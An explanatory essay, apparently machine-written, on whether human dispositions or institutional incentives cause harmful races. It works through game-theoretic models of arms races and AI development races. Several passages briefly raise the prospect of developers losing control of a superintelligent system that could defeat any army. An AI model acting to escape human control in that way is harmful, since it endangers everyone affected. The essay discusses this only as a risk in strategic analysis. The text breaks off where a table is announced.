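# Whether Human Dispositions or Institutional Incentives Drive Harmful Races

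## What a harmful race is and what would count as its cause

A harmful race is a competition in which each side speeds up or takes more risk in response to the others, and all end up worse off than if all had held back. Governments can fall into one by matching each other's weapons programmes, scientists by rushing to publish before a rival, and companies by cutting testing short because a competitor is about to launch. Scholars agree fairly well on what these races look like but disagree about what causes them.

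The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) explains the work of the economist Fred Hirsch with an example that has most of the parts of a harmful race. One man in a circus crowd goes up on tiptoe for a better view, and soon everyone does the same. Nobody sees more than when the whole crowd stood flat, and everyone's feet hurt, but anyone who comes down alone can't see past the people in front.

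Plenty of competition is nothing like this. Bakers who compete for customers may end up making more and better bread. Hirsch's interest was in goods whose supply cannot grow much, which he called positional goods. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, works through the case of attractive jobs: if three are open and many people apply, the three best-qualified applicants get them. Suppose every applicant now studies for an extra year. The ranking may not move at all, there are still three jobs, and everyone has paid for the year. Hirsch described this kind of contest as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is another's loss, but as Tyssedal points out, his main complaint was that it tends to be worse than that, because the effort itself goes to waste. (If the extra year taught the applicants something useful, some of the waste disappears, so a fixed number of prizes does not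 settle the matter.)

"Worse off" in the definition is meant in absolute terms. A country can widen its lead over a rival during an arms race and still end up poorer and in more danger. The forum essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes this point about competition between the United States and China. "All" also takes in people outside the race, so a race counts as harmful only if outsiders' gains don't make up for the racers' losses. Two shops in a price war may both want it to end, but their customers gain what the shops lose, and few people would want the shops to agree on prices.

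### Three places to look for the cause

One account of harmful races is that they are caused by dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to want or do certain things across situations, such as hostility, a taste for risk or a wish to win. A second is that they are caused by institutional incentives, which are rewards or penalties that rules, markets, employers or governments attach to an action, whoever fills the role. The third is that the structure of the game is enough to cause a race, because each side's result depends on what the others do in a way that means ordinary, sensible people will race, even if nobody designed the contest and nobody enjoys it.

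Political scientists have argued for decades over a very similar list to explain war. In *Man, the State, and War*, Kenneth Waltz (1959) asked where the major causes of war lie and sorted the answers of philosophers and statesmen into three "images". In the first image, wars come from human nature, through selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. In the second, they come from the internal make-up of states, so that bad states start wars and good ones would live in peace. In the third, they come from the lack of any authority above states. Each state judges its own grievances and any state may use force at any time, so all of them must stay ready for it. Waltz first called these "levels of analysis", but explains in the preface to the 2001 edition that this term makes the choice between them sound like a matter of taste. An image, by contrast, is a picture of the world that leaves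 some things out so that others show.

Every remedy for war assumes one of these explanations. If human wickedness causes war, reforming governments will not do much good, and if the cause is the lack of an authority above states, neither will converting individuals. Waltz compares a mismatched remedy to removing the appendix of a patient with infected tonsils. One of his cases is Richard Cobden, a British politician who argued in 1849 that despotisms caused war and that self-governing peoples would restrain their governments. A few years later England went to war with Russia, though nobody had attacked England. Cobden opposed the war and lost his seat in 1857.

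Waltz's images fit the three accounts of races only loosely. Human nature is broader than disposition, since dispositions differ from person to person, and a nature that everyone shares cannot explain why one contest turns into a race and another does not. The make-up of states is one of many sources of institutional incentives. The lack of an authority is also, in a way, a fact about institutions, because it means that one is missing. The second and third accounts differ roughly in that somebody sets an institutional incentive and could set it differently, while a structure can arise without anyone creating it, as it did at the circus.

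### Payoffs, best replies and two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the structural account precise. In one example, two rivals, A and B, each choose once between holding back and racing, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell shows both players' payoffs, which are numbers for how good the outcome is for each of them, with A's first.

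| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the most, given what B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply either way, and B's too, since the table is symmetrical. So both race and get 1 each, though both would get 3 if they both held back. This game is called the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to testify against the other. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* lists arms races among the game's standard uses in international relations.

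Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, as with the crowd on tiptoe, where no one sees better than if everyone stood flat, but anyone who stops alone sees less.

If a player who races while the other holds back gets 2 instead of 4, racing is still the best reply to racing (1 against 0), but the best reply to restraint is now restraint (3 against 2). This game is a Stag Hunt, and it has two equilibria, one where both players hold back and one where both race. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff only if a player thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Two players who both want restraint can therefore still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

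The name goes back to a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and Waltz builds much of his case on it. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, which would feed them all. A hare, enough to feed one man, comes within reach of one of them. He grabs it, and the stag gets away. The man can see that keeping faith serves him in the long run, but also that if he lets the hare go, his neighbour may leave his post to chase it. Waltz thinks that calling the man greedy or short-sighted misses this difficulty. To trust the plan, the man would need to know that all five see their interest in the same way, would respond alike to any surprise and will stay where they are. Better character would help, but each man would also have to know that the others had it.

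In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis, another political scientist, applied the same reasoning to states. He wrote that anarchy, in which nobody can enforce agreements, "encourages behavior that leaves all concerned worse off than they could be", even when every state would be content to keep things as they are. He also argued that the sizes of the payoffs matter, not just their order. Cooperation becomes more likely when a state would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, and when mutual restraint would bring large benefits and mutual racing would do great harm.

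We can't conclude from a race's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that its cause is structural and the people in it are blameless, because payoffs depend on both the rules and the players' preferences. The rules determine which outcome follows from the players' choices, and the preferences determine what that outcome is worth to each player. In the earlier Stag Hunt, racing alone brings 2. If the two players dislike each other, and beating the other is worth an extra 2, racing alone is worth 4 and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the rules haven't changed. Racing alone is also worth 4 if the players feel nothing about each other but an employer pays a clear winner a bonus worth 2. An observer who sees only the final payoff table can't tell whether spite or a bonus produced it.

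### Two tests

To tell whether human dispositions or institutional incentives drive a harmful race, one has to either replace the people under the same rules or change the rules for the same people.

Waltz applies the replacement test to the Cold War as a thought experiment. In 1959 the Soviet Union may well have posed the greatest threat of war, but it did not follow that the other states would live at peace if it disappeared, since wars had gone on for centuries and the Soviet Union had existed for only decades. If a race continues after quite different people take over, their predecessors' particular dispositions were not necessary for it, but if it stops, those dispositions were necessary, at least under the rules then in place.

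The replacements may share the traits that mattered, though. If the same elections or promotions selected both the old leaders and the new ones, the swap barely changes the dispositions it is meant to test. Replacing the people on only one side is a different experiment, and its results can mislead. Waltz's example is the 1930s, when the Western democracies became more inclined to peace and Hitler became more belligerent, which doesn't show that a peaceful disposition causes war.

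Waltz illustrates the rule test with bank robbery. If law enforcement gets weaker while everything else stays the same, there will be more robberies, and one can predict this without knowing anything about the robbers. But some people will try to rob a bank and others will not, however good or bad the police are, so explaining why a particular man robbed a particular bank requires looking at his motives. Waltz calls the weak enforcement a permissive cause and the motive an efficient cause. By the same distinction, the lack of an authority above states explains why wars keep happening, and the acts of particular people and governments explain why a given war broke out.

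If a change of rules stops a race, that shows rules can control the race, but it does not settle whether the old rules caused it. Suppose a new rule fines each of the two players who dislike each other 2 for racing. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the payoff for mutual racing falls from 1 to −1, so each player now does best by holding back whatever the other does, and the race stops. But it was their dislike that had turned a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the fine works on spiteful people as well as on anyone else. Waltz finds the same gap between cause and remedy in Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who blamed violence on human passion but relied on the state to contain it, which meant changing people's surroundings and leaving the passion as it was.

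A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the factor it removed may still have been a cause. If people who feel nothing about each other replace the two enemies, the game becomes a Stag Hunt again, in which mutual racing is still an equilibrium. If the newcomers inherit a race in progress, each may keep racing because the other does. Removing the dislike would then have no visible effect, even though it was a real cause. A rule change can fail in the same way if people keep the expectations they formed under the old rules.

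A race may need both a certain kind of person and a certain kind of rule, so both tests can succeed on the same race. They then do not settle how much of the result to assign to each cause. Waltz accepted that no single image is adequate, but still called the third image the final explanation of war for as long as there are separate states. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), a close rereading of Waltz's book, finds conceptual and logical errors in the steps that lead to this ranking and traces them partly to the problem of fitting the three images together. The bank example also suggests a reason to doubt the ranking. The robberies would not happen without a permissive cause, but they would not happen without the motives either, so calling one of them deeper takes a further argument.

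### Racing, and being rewarded for it

Both tests assume that the players understand their own payoffs, but they may not. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) distinguishes people who are racing from a situation that rewards racing. She imagines a room of chess champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing does not make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, the fact that many companies are building AI very fast does not show that doing so is in their interest.

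Grace cares about this because people use the word "race" to excuse speed that puts others at great risk, or to justify giving up on coordination on the grounds that rivals have too much to gain from racing ever to stop. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race, which behaviour alone doesn't establish. She compares the confusion to cities that each strain to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling hard doesn't show which.

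Grace's earlier essay for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), explains how the payoffs might differ from those of a classic arms race, in which one side can at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that a sprint might drown everyone, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. In the numbers used above, the thin ice has the same effect as the fine. Sprinting alone is worth 2, sprinting together is worth −1, and holding back is best whatever Bob does. The claim that a rival "would race anyway", which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes as a common argument for an American push, is then no reason to race, though it would be a good one in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

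Grace says only that AI developers could be on thin ice, and none of this proves that they are. Which game they are in depends partly on how much a slower pace improves safety and how bad it is to come second. The answer may also differ from person to person. Grace notes that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft. Researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may have a large one, so racing can benefit the people in the contest and hardly anyone else. If it doesn't benefit even them, they are racing by mistake, and better information might stop them without any change in the people or the rules.

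## How payoffs and mutual suspicion can make racing the best choice

Grace's thin-ice example shows that enough danger can change which game two rivals are playing, and how much is enough depends on what they stand to win and lose. Suppose each of two rivals chooses once whether to build a very powerful AI system. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, its system causes a disaster with probability p, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise, the builder gains W and the rival loses L. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the first system determines the outcome for both in the same way.

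A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, while mutual restraint is worth 0. Building alone is the better of the two when (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which rearranges to

p < W / (W + D)

Below this threshold the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above it the game is a Stag Hunt, because if one side builds, the other still does best to build too, as long as p is below 100%. Building then gives it an even chance of coming first and, in this set-up, adds no danger.

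If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is W/(W + 9W), or 10%. It would be 50% if the two were equally large, and 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad. The table uses the first case, with W and L both set to 10 and D set to 90. Its last column shows how sure a side must be that the other will hold back before doing the same becomes the better choice.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
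|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | No amount is enough |
| 11% | 0 | −1 | −9.9 | −18.8 | 90% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |

Just above the threshold, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. At 11%, each side has to be about 90% sure that the other will hold back, so a little doubt will lead both to resume building.

The threshold does not depend on L, the loss from coming second. Fear of defeat, however great, gives a government no reason to build if its rival is sure to hold back. But when the government is unsure, a larger L means it needs more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a 20% chance of disaster, raising L from 10 to 30 raises the confidence needed from 44% to 62%.

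The result depends on the strong assumptions that both sides agree on p, that p is the same whoever builds, and that hurrying does not raise it. It also depends heavily on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If each finished system instead brings its own separate chance of disaster, then with the table's numbers, a p above about 11% makes building a mistake even against a rival who builds. This is Grace's thin ice scenario, and the game is then a Stag Hunt only when p is between 10% and 11%.

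### What a leader privately stands to gain

W and D measure what the outcomes are worth to whoever makes the decision, and leaders have stakes that their countries or companies do not share. If glory is worth an extra 20 to a leader who wins, W rises from 10 to 30 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Hatred of the rival changes both W and D. A leader who values the rival's ruin at 5 gains 15 from winning. The same leader loses only 85 in a disaster, because the disaster ruins the rival too, so the threshold becomes 15%.

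A leader who fears ageing and hopes that a superintelligent system would cure it has more to gain from building one and, if already old, fewer years to lose in a disaster. Both raise the threshold. But a rival's system might provide the same cure, so this fear is a reason to want someone to build it, not especially to be first. If both leaders fear ageing strongly enough, they may even prefer a race to mutual restraint, and the harm then falls on everyone who faces the risk but doesn't share their hope of a cure.

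At a 20% chance of disaster, one leader who wants glory is enough to start a race. That leader builds no matter what the rival does. A rival who doesn't want glory would gladly hold back if the first leader did too, but knows that won't happen and so builds as well.

### The security dilemma

When both leaders would answer restraint with restraint, a race can start only if one of them doubts the other. Steps that one side takes purely for its own safety can create that doubt. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about being attacked or dominated, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes the other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst too.

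In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis compares states with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being exploited can wait to see what the other side does, but a more vulnerable state has to act on the first ambiguous sign, just as a starving hunter may go for the hare even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Two features of weapons also matter: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Together they give four situations.

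| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive preparations look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but all sides may be able to feel safe at once |
| They look different | No dilemma, but aggression can pay; an aggressor's weapons give warning | Safest |

The pressure to race can depend heavily on the type of weapon. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to care how many the other builds. Submarine-based missiles can destroy cities, which deters an attack, but they are little use against other submarines. If both sides rely on submarine-based missiles and want only to deter, each can largely ignore how many the other has.

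Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful about the value of a defensive advantage. Such an advantage encourages every state to acquire defensive weapons, whatever its motives, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful. States with strong defences may therefore be safe but still unable to convince each other of their motives. Montgomery argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

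Leaders make matters worse when they assume their good intentions are obvious. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear it, much as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved hostility, and nobody had to consider whether the Soviet Union was simply afraid. The opposite error can be just as harmful. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure.

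### How a small chance of hostility can spread

If everyone knows that the game is a Stag Hunt, it is hard to see why sensible leaders would not agree to hold back. Jervis's answer was partly that leaders misunderstand their situation. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that leaders can end up racing even without this misunderstanding. They build on the economist Thomas Schelling's story of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

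In the model, two leaders decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A leader who arms bears a cost c, and gains µ if the other does not arm. A leader who stays unarmed while the other arms loses d, which is larger than any possible c, so arming is always the best response if the other side arms.

Each leader knows their own c but not the other's. c covers more than money. A leader may have a low c because they enjoy the prestige of heading a nuclear state, want to please a powerful constituency or have cheap access to nuclear material. Another may have a high c because they would rather spend the money on reducing poverty. Leaders whose c is below µ arm whatever the other side does. We can call them hostile, though some of them can just get weapons cheaply. All other leaders would hold back if the other side did.

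Suppose arming costs a leader c, brings a gain of µ if the rival is unarmed, and prevents a loss of d if the rival is armed. A leader who thinks the rival will arm with probability q does best to arm if c is less than (1 − q)µ + qd. If costs are evenly spread between 0 and 8, µ is 0.4 and d is 10, then 5% of leaders are hostile, meaning they would arm even if they were sure the rival would not. The other leaders know this, and a 5% chance of facing an armed rival makes arming worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, which is 11% of leaders. An 11% chance then makes arming worthwhile for 18%, and repeating the step gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally everyone.

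An ordinary Stag Hunt has two equilibria, but now the only equilibrium is for both sides to arm, even though there is a 90% chance that neither leader is hostile. Making hostile leaders rarer does not help, because any chance of hostility above zero is enough to start the chain of suspicion that leads everyone to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström call the exact requirement the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of possible leaders with a cost of c or less, F(c) × d must be at least c at every cost level. This means that, whatever a leader's cost, the danger from those more inclined to arm must be enough to make that leader arm too.

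Suspicion does not always spread this way. In an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, states were either greedy or peaceful, and the peaceful ones had no reason to arm if greedy ones were rare enough. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) shows that the chain also breaks if some leaders would stay unarmed even against an armed rival. If the costs are spread between 0 and 20, for instance, and µ is raised to 1 so that 5% of leaders are still hostile, the share who arm settles at about 9%. A small chance of hostility leads to widespread arming only when many leaders are moderately wary, and how many real leaders are like that is an empirical question the model leaves open. The model also assumes that leaders follow the reasoning to its end, which takes nine rounds in the example, and real leaders may well stop sooner.

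Still, the model shows that beliefs about dispositions can drive a race between two peaceful leaders. The beliefs need not be mistaken, since 5% of possible leaders in the example really are hostile. The replacement test can miss this role of dispositions. The race continues if another peaceful pair takes over, and even if a peaceful leader replaces a hostile one, unless the other side learns what the new leader is like. Dispositions still matter because the fear would not start if hostile leaders could never come to power and everybody knew it. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the fear cannot spread if even one leader's preferences are common knowledge, so information can also stop the process without any change in leaders or rules.

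Institutions can also strengthen the fear. Baliga and Sjöström describe an extension, developed with David Lucca, in which some leaders lose office only if they stay unarmed while the rival arms. For these leaders, the value of office is added to d, the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. In this model, their regimes are more prone to conflict than either dictatorships or full democracies, even though the leaders' characters are the same in all three.

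### What talk can and cannot do

Suppose the two leaders can exchange messages before they decide whether to arm, but nothing enforces their promises. Every leader, hostile or not, wants the other side to stay unarmed, so each has a reason to send whatever message is most reassuring. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race would still be certain even if the messages sorted leaders into a tougher group that admits to being tough and a softer group that promises peace.

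A stranger arrangement does work. The very tough leaders, who include all the hostile ones, say "Dove", and so do the normal leaders, who have the highest costs of arming. The fairly tough leaders in between say "Hawk". If both leaders say "Hawk", neither arms, because each knows the other isn't hostile. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", the very tough leaders arm and the normal ones don't.

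No leader gains by changing their message. Very tough leaders say Dove to catch normal leaders unarmed. Normal leaders say Dove because they would end up in more races if they said Hawk. Fairly tough leaders care most about matching the other side's choice, and saying Hawk removes all doubt about what that choice will be. When two leaders both say Dove, each knows that the other is not a fairly tough leader who would have passed the fear along, so a normal leader can accept the remaining risk that the other is very tough.

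Without talk, the chance that both sides hold back was zero. With talk, it approaches 100% as hostile leaders become rarer, but they must be very rare for it to get close. With 5% hostile leaders, as in the example, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give a 44% chance that both hold back, a 32% chance that both arm and a 24% chance that one arms alone. Even if µ is so small that only 0.1% are hostile, the chance that both hold back is only 86%. Leaders can also ignore each other's messages, and then the race returns. Such talk is useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both sides arm whatever they hear.

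Provocation by outsiders can make countries more likely to arm. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants one country to arm and knows its leader well. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when that leader would otherwise hold back but could be frightened into arming. The other country expects trouble and becomes more likely to arm, so the first country's leader arms in response. Both leaders understand the extremist's strategy, but neither can safely ignore the provocation while expecting the other to react to it. The extremist's silence doesn't reassure the other country either, because it may mean that the leader is hawkish enough to arm without being provoked.

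### Could rivals trust each other over superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to a race between the United States and China for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They grant supporters of an American race their assumptions that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, know this and put survival first. Under these assumptions, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. The builder might also lose control of the system, which by assumption could defeat any army. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual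 restraint even to being the only one building superintelligence.

Their illustrative payoffs for a state are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They therefore believe a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect.

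Another of their examples is much less encouraging. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A government that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome will build. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build one. Most of the disagreement about whether a treaty is realistic lies between 11% and 90% confidence, and payoffs chosen for illustration can't settle it.

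Those who favour racing, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect whoever has superintelligence to dominate those without it. On this view, a race is inevitable and relying on a rival's restraint may be dangerously naive. Inspections are risky too, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which rivals can observe without inspecting anything sensitive. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed.

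Their argument is weaker where they suggest that two states could establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational. Baliga and Sjöström's leaders are rational, yet they all arm because they don't know each other's stakes. No inspector can measure a leader's wish for glory or fear of death. A decisive military advantage also makes it far worse to hold back while the other side arms. In the model, this means a larger d and a chain that spreads more easily.

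Verification partly solves this problem, because a state that can see what its rival is doing has less need to guess the rival's motives. But it helps only if the state would still have time to respond after catching the rival cheating. Data centres take a long time to build, which allows more time to respond and so favours restraint. However, Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage would probably require an extremely rapid leap in capability, which would leave less time. A government that agrees to hold back also cannot bind its successors, as Jervis warned, so each side has to guess what future leaders will stand to gain or lose.

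## Models of the AI race: how prizes, shared danger and hostility set the speed

The leaders in those games could only build or hold back, but real AI developers also choose how fast to go and how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a skill level, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

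The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains a tenth of the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams. If μ is 0.1, it gains ten times that gap, so even the least skilled team can win by dropping precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. Here e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. If e is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

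### How much safety a team gives up

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and his colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its best rival may have been ahead by less than ε, and the chance of overtaking that rival works out at ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its system is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

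se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, every team chooses total safety and the probability is zero. Extra teams increase the danger because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom bears the consequences of its own carelessness.

With μ set to 1, the formula gives these risks of disaster:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
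|---|---|---|
| Four teams | 75% | 50% |
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |

All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the enmity between AI developers or the weight of skill in their race.

### Why the order of removal matters

Going from four bitter rivals to two milder ones cuts the risk by 75 percentage points. If enmity falls first, that change cuts the risk by 25 points, and merging the teams cuts it by another 50. If the teams merge first, merging cuts the risk by 25 points and lower enmity cuts it by another 50. Lower enmity therefore accounts for one-third or two-thirds of the reduction, depending on which change comes first.

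With no enmity, the risk would be zero however many teams competed, and it would also be zero with only one team. Measured by how much risk disappears when a cause is removed, hostility and the presence of rivals are each responsible for all 75 points.

Running the replacement test and the rule test separately and adding the results understates how much the two changes reduce the risk together. Replacing the bitter teams with milder ones cuts the risk by 25 points, and so does merging the bitter teams. These cuts add up to 50 points, but making both changes cuts the risk by 75.

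The biologist Richard Lewontin described the same difficulty in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Lewontin thought it just as senseless to credit some inches of a person's height to genes and the rest to environment.

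In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted genes and environment with forces in Newtonian physics. Gravity and an electric charge may both pull on a particle, but we can say how much each contributes, because each would produce a definite acceleration by itself and the two add up to what we observe. Enmity and the number of teams don't add up in this way, because each makes the other more dangerous. Sober also distinguished how much each cause contributed from which one made more difference. The second question can have an answer even when the first has none, provided we specify what each cause is being compared with. For four teams with an enmity of 1, halving the enmity makes exactly as much difference as halving the number of teams.

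Each cause's share depends on the order of the halvings partly because the shares are counted in percentage points. In either order, the first halving raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 25 points, from 25% to 50%, and the second raises it by 50 points, to 100%. Each halving doubles the chance, so the two causes have equal shares in both orders if we count doublings instead. But this stops working once the chance reaches 100%, and nothing about the race makes doublings the correct unit.

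Even a fair way of dividing the risk would not separate dispositions from institutional incentives, because enmity can come from either. The same is true of the extra 2 for winning that turned the earlier Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, which changes how people regard each other, and by sharing discoveries and merging projects, which change what a loser receives.

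### Do more rivals make a race worse?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of competitors using a different model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

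They also find a critical market size, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms race for a prize with negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to whoever builds it but carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 100. A firm on its own would expect to lose 12 by building AGI, so it would not build it. But if ten other firms are going ahead regardless, staying out barely reduces the danger to the firm and gives up its chance at the 10. Joining is then the better choice, unlike on Grace's thin ice, where each extra runner added enough danger to make joining a mistake.

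Firms in that position might well want someone to stop them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, says the model explains why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in going faster. The model shows that these actions are consistent, but not that the executives actually want to be stopped.

When each firm gets more money and computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but catastrophe becomes less likely if the industry is below the critical size and more likely if it is above it. A government that restricts computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous.

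A year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the contest, but if any player exceeds an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits all of them. Two rivals are much worse than one, yet adding a third and a fourth tends to make the players more careful.

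The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who causes the danger. Armstrong and his colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by being careless. In Polborn's model, a player who loosens restrictions beyond everyone else's creates extra danger whether or not that player wins, and in a larger field a small step is less likely to decide who wins. His equilibrium condition implies that two players are the most dangerous number only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe.

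The preferences of that most reckless player alone determine how much caution the group can sustain. All the players end up acting equally recklessly, even if they care very differently about winning, because anyone with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to match without adding any danger. Replacing the most reckless player with a more cautious one can therefore make everybody safer, but replacing all the others changes nothing. Dispositions matter a great deal here, but only that one player's, so an average across the industry would be misleading.

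However, if small advantages in power are decisive enough, every player drops all restrictions, even if they all care only a little about winning. Total recklessness is also always an equilibrium in Polborn's model, because one player's caution doesn't prevent the catastrophe if the others are reckless.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

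In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their total expected value, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Delay helps because safety research continues, so the labs know more by the time they reach each level of capability. It also adds some danger, because the labs spend longer at each level.

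The gap comes from what each lab counts when it considers another month of delay. Let V be the danger removed if all three labs delay for a month, measured as a fall in the cumulative hazard. A lab that delays alone removes a third of V. It loses 0.25% of its expected value because its profits come later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. So it slows down only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, or V is at least about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three labs delay, which removes all of V and leaves their odds unchanged, so another month is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%. A racing lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would remove 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires.

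Gan attributes this difference to two forces, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on the other labs, so the lab leaves it out of its own calculation. The table shows the chance of catastrophe and the length of the takeoff period with and without each force. The 37-month figure comes from putting the research share for that case into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

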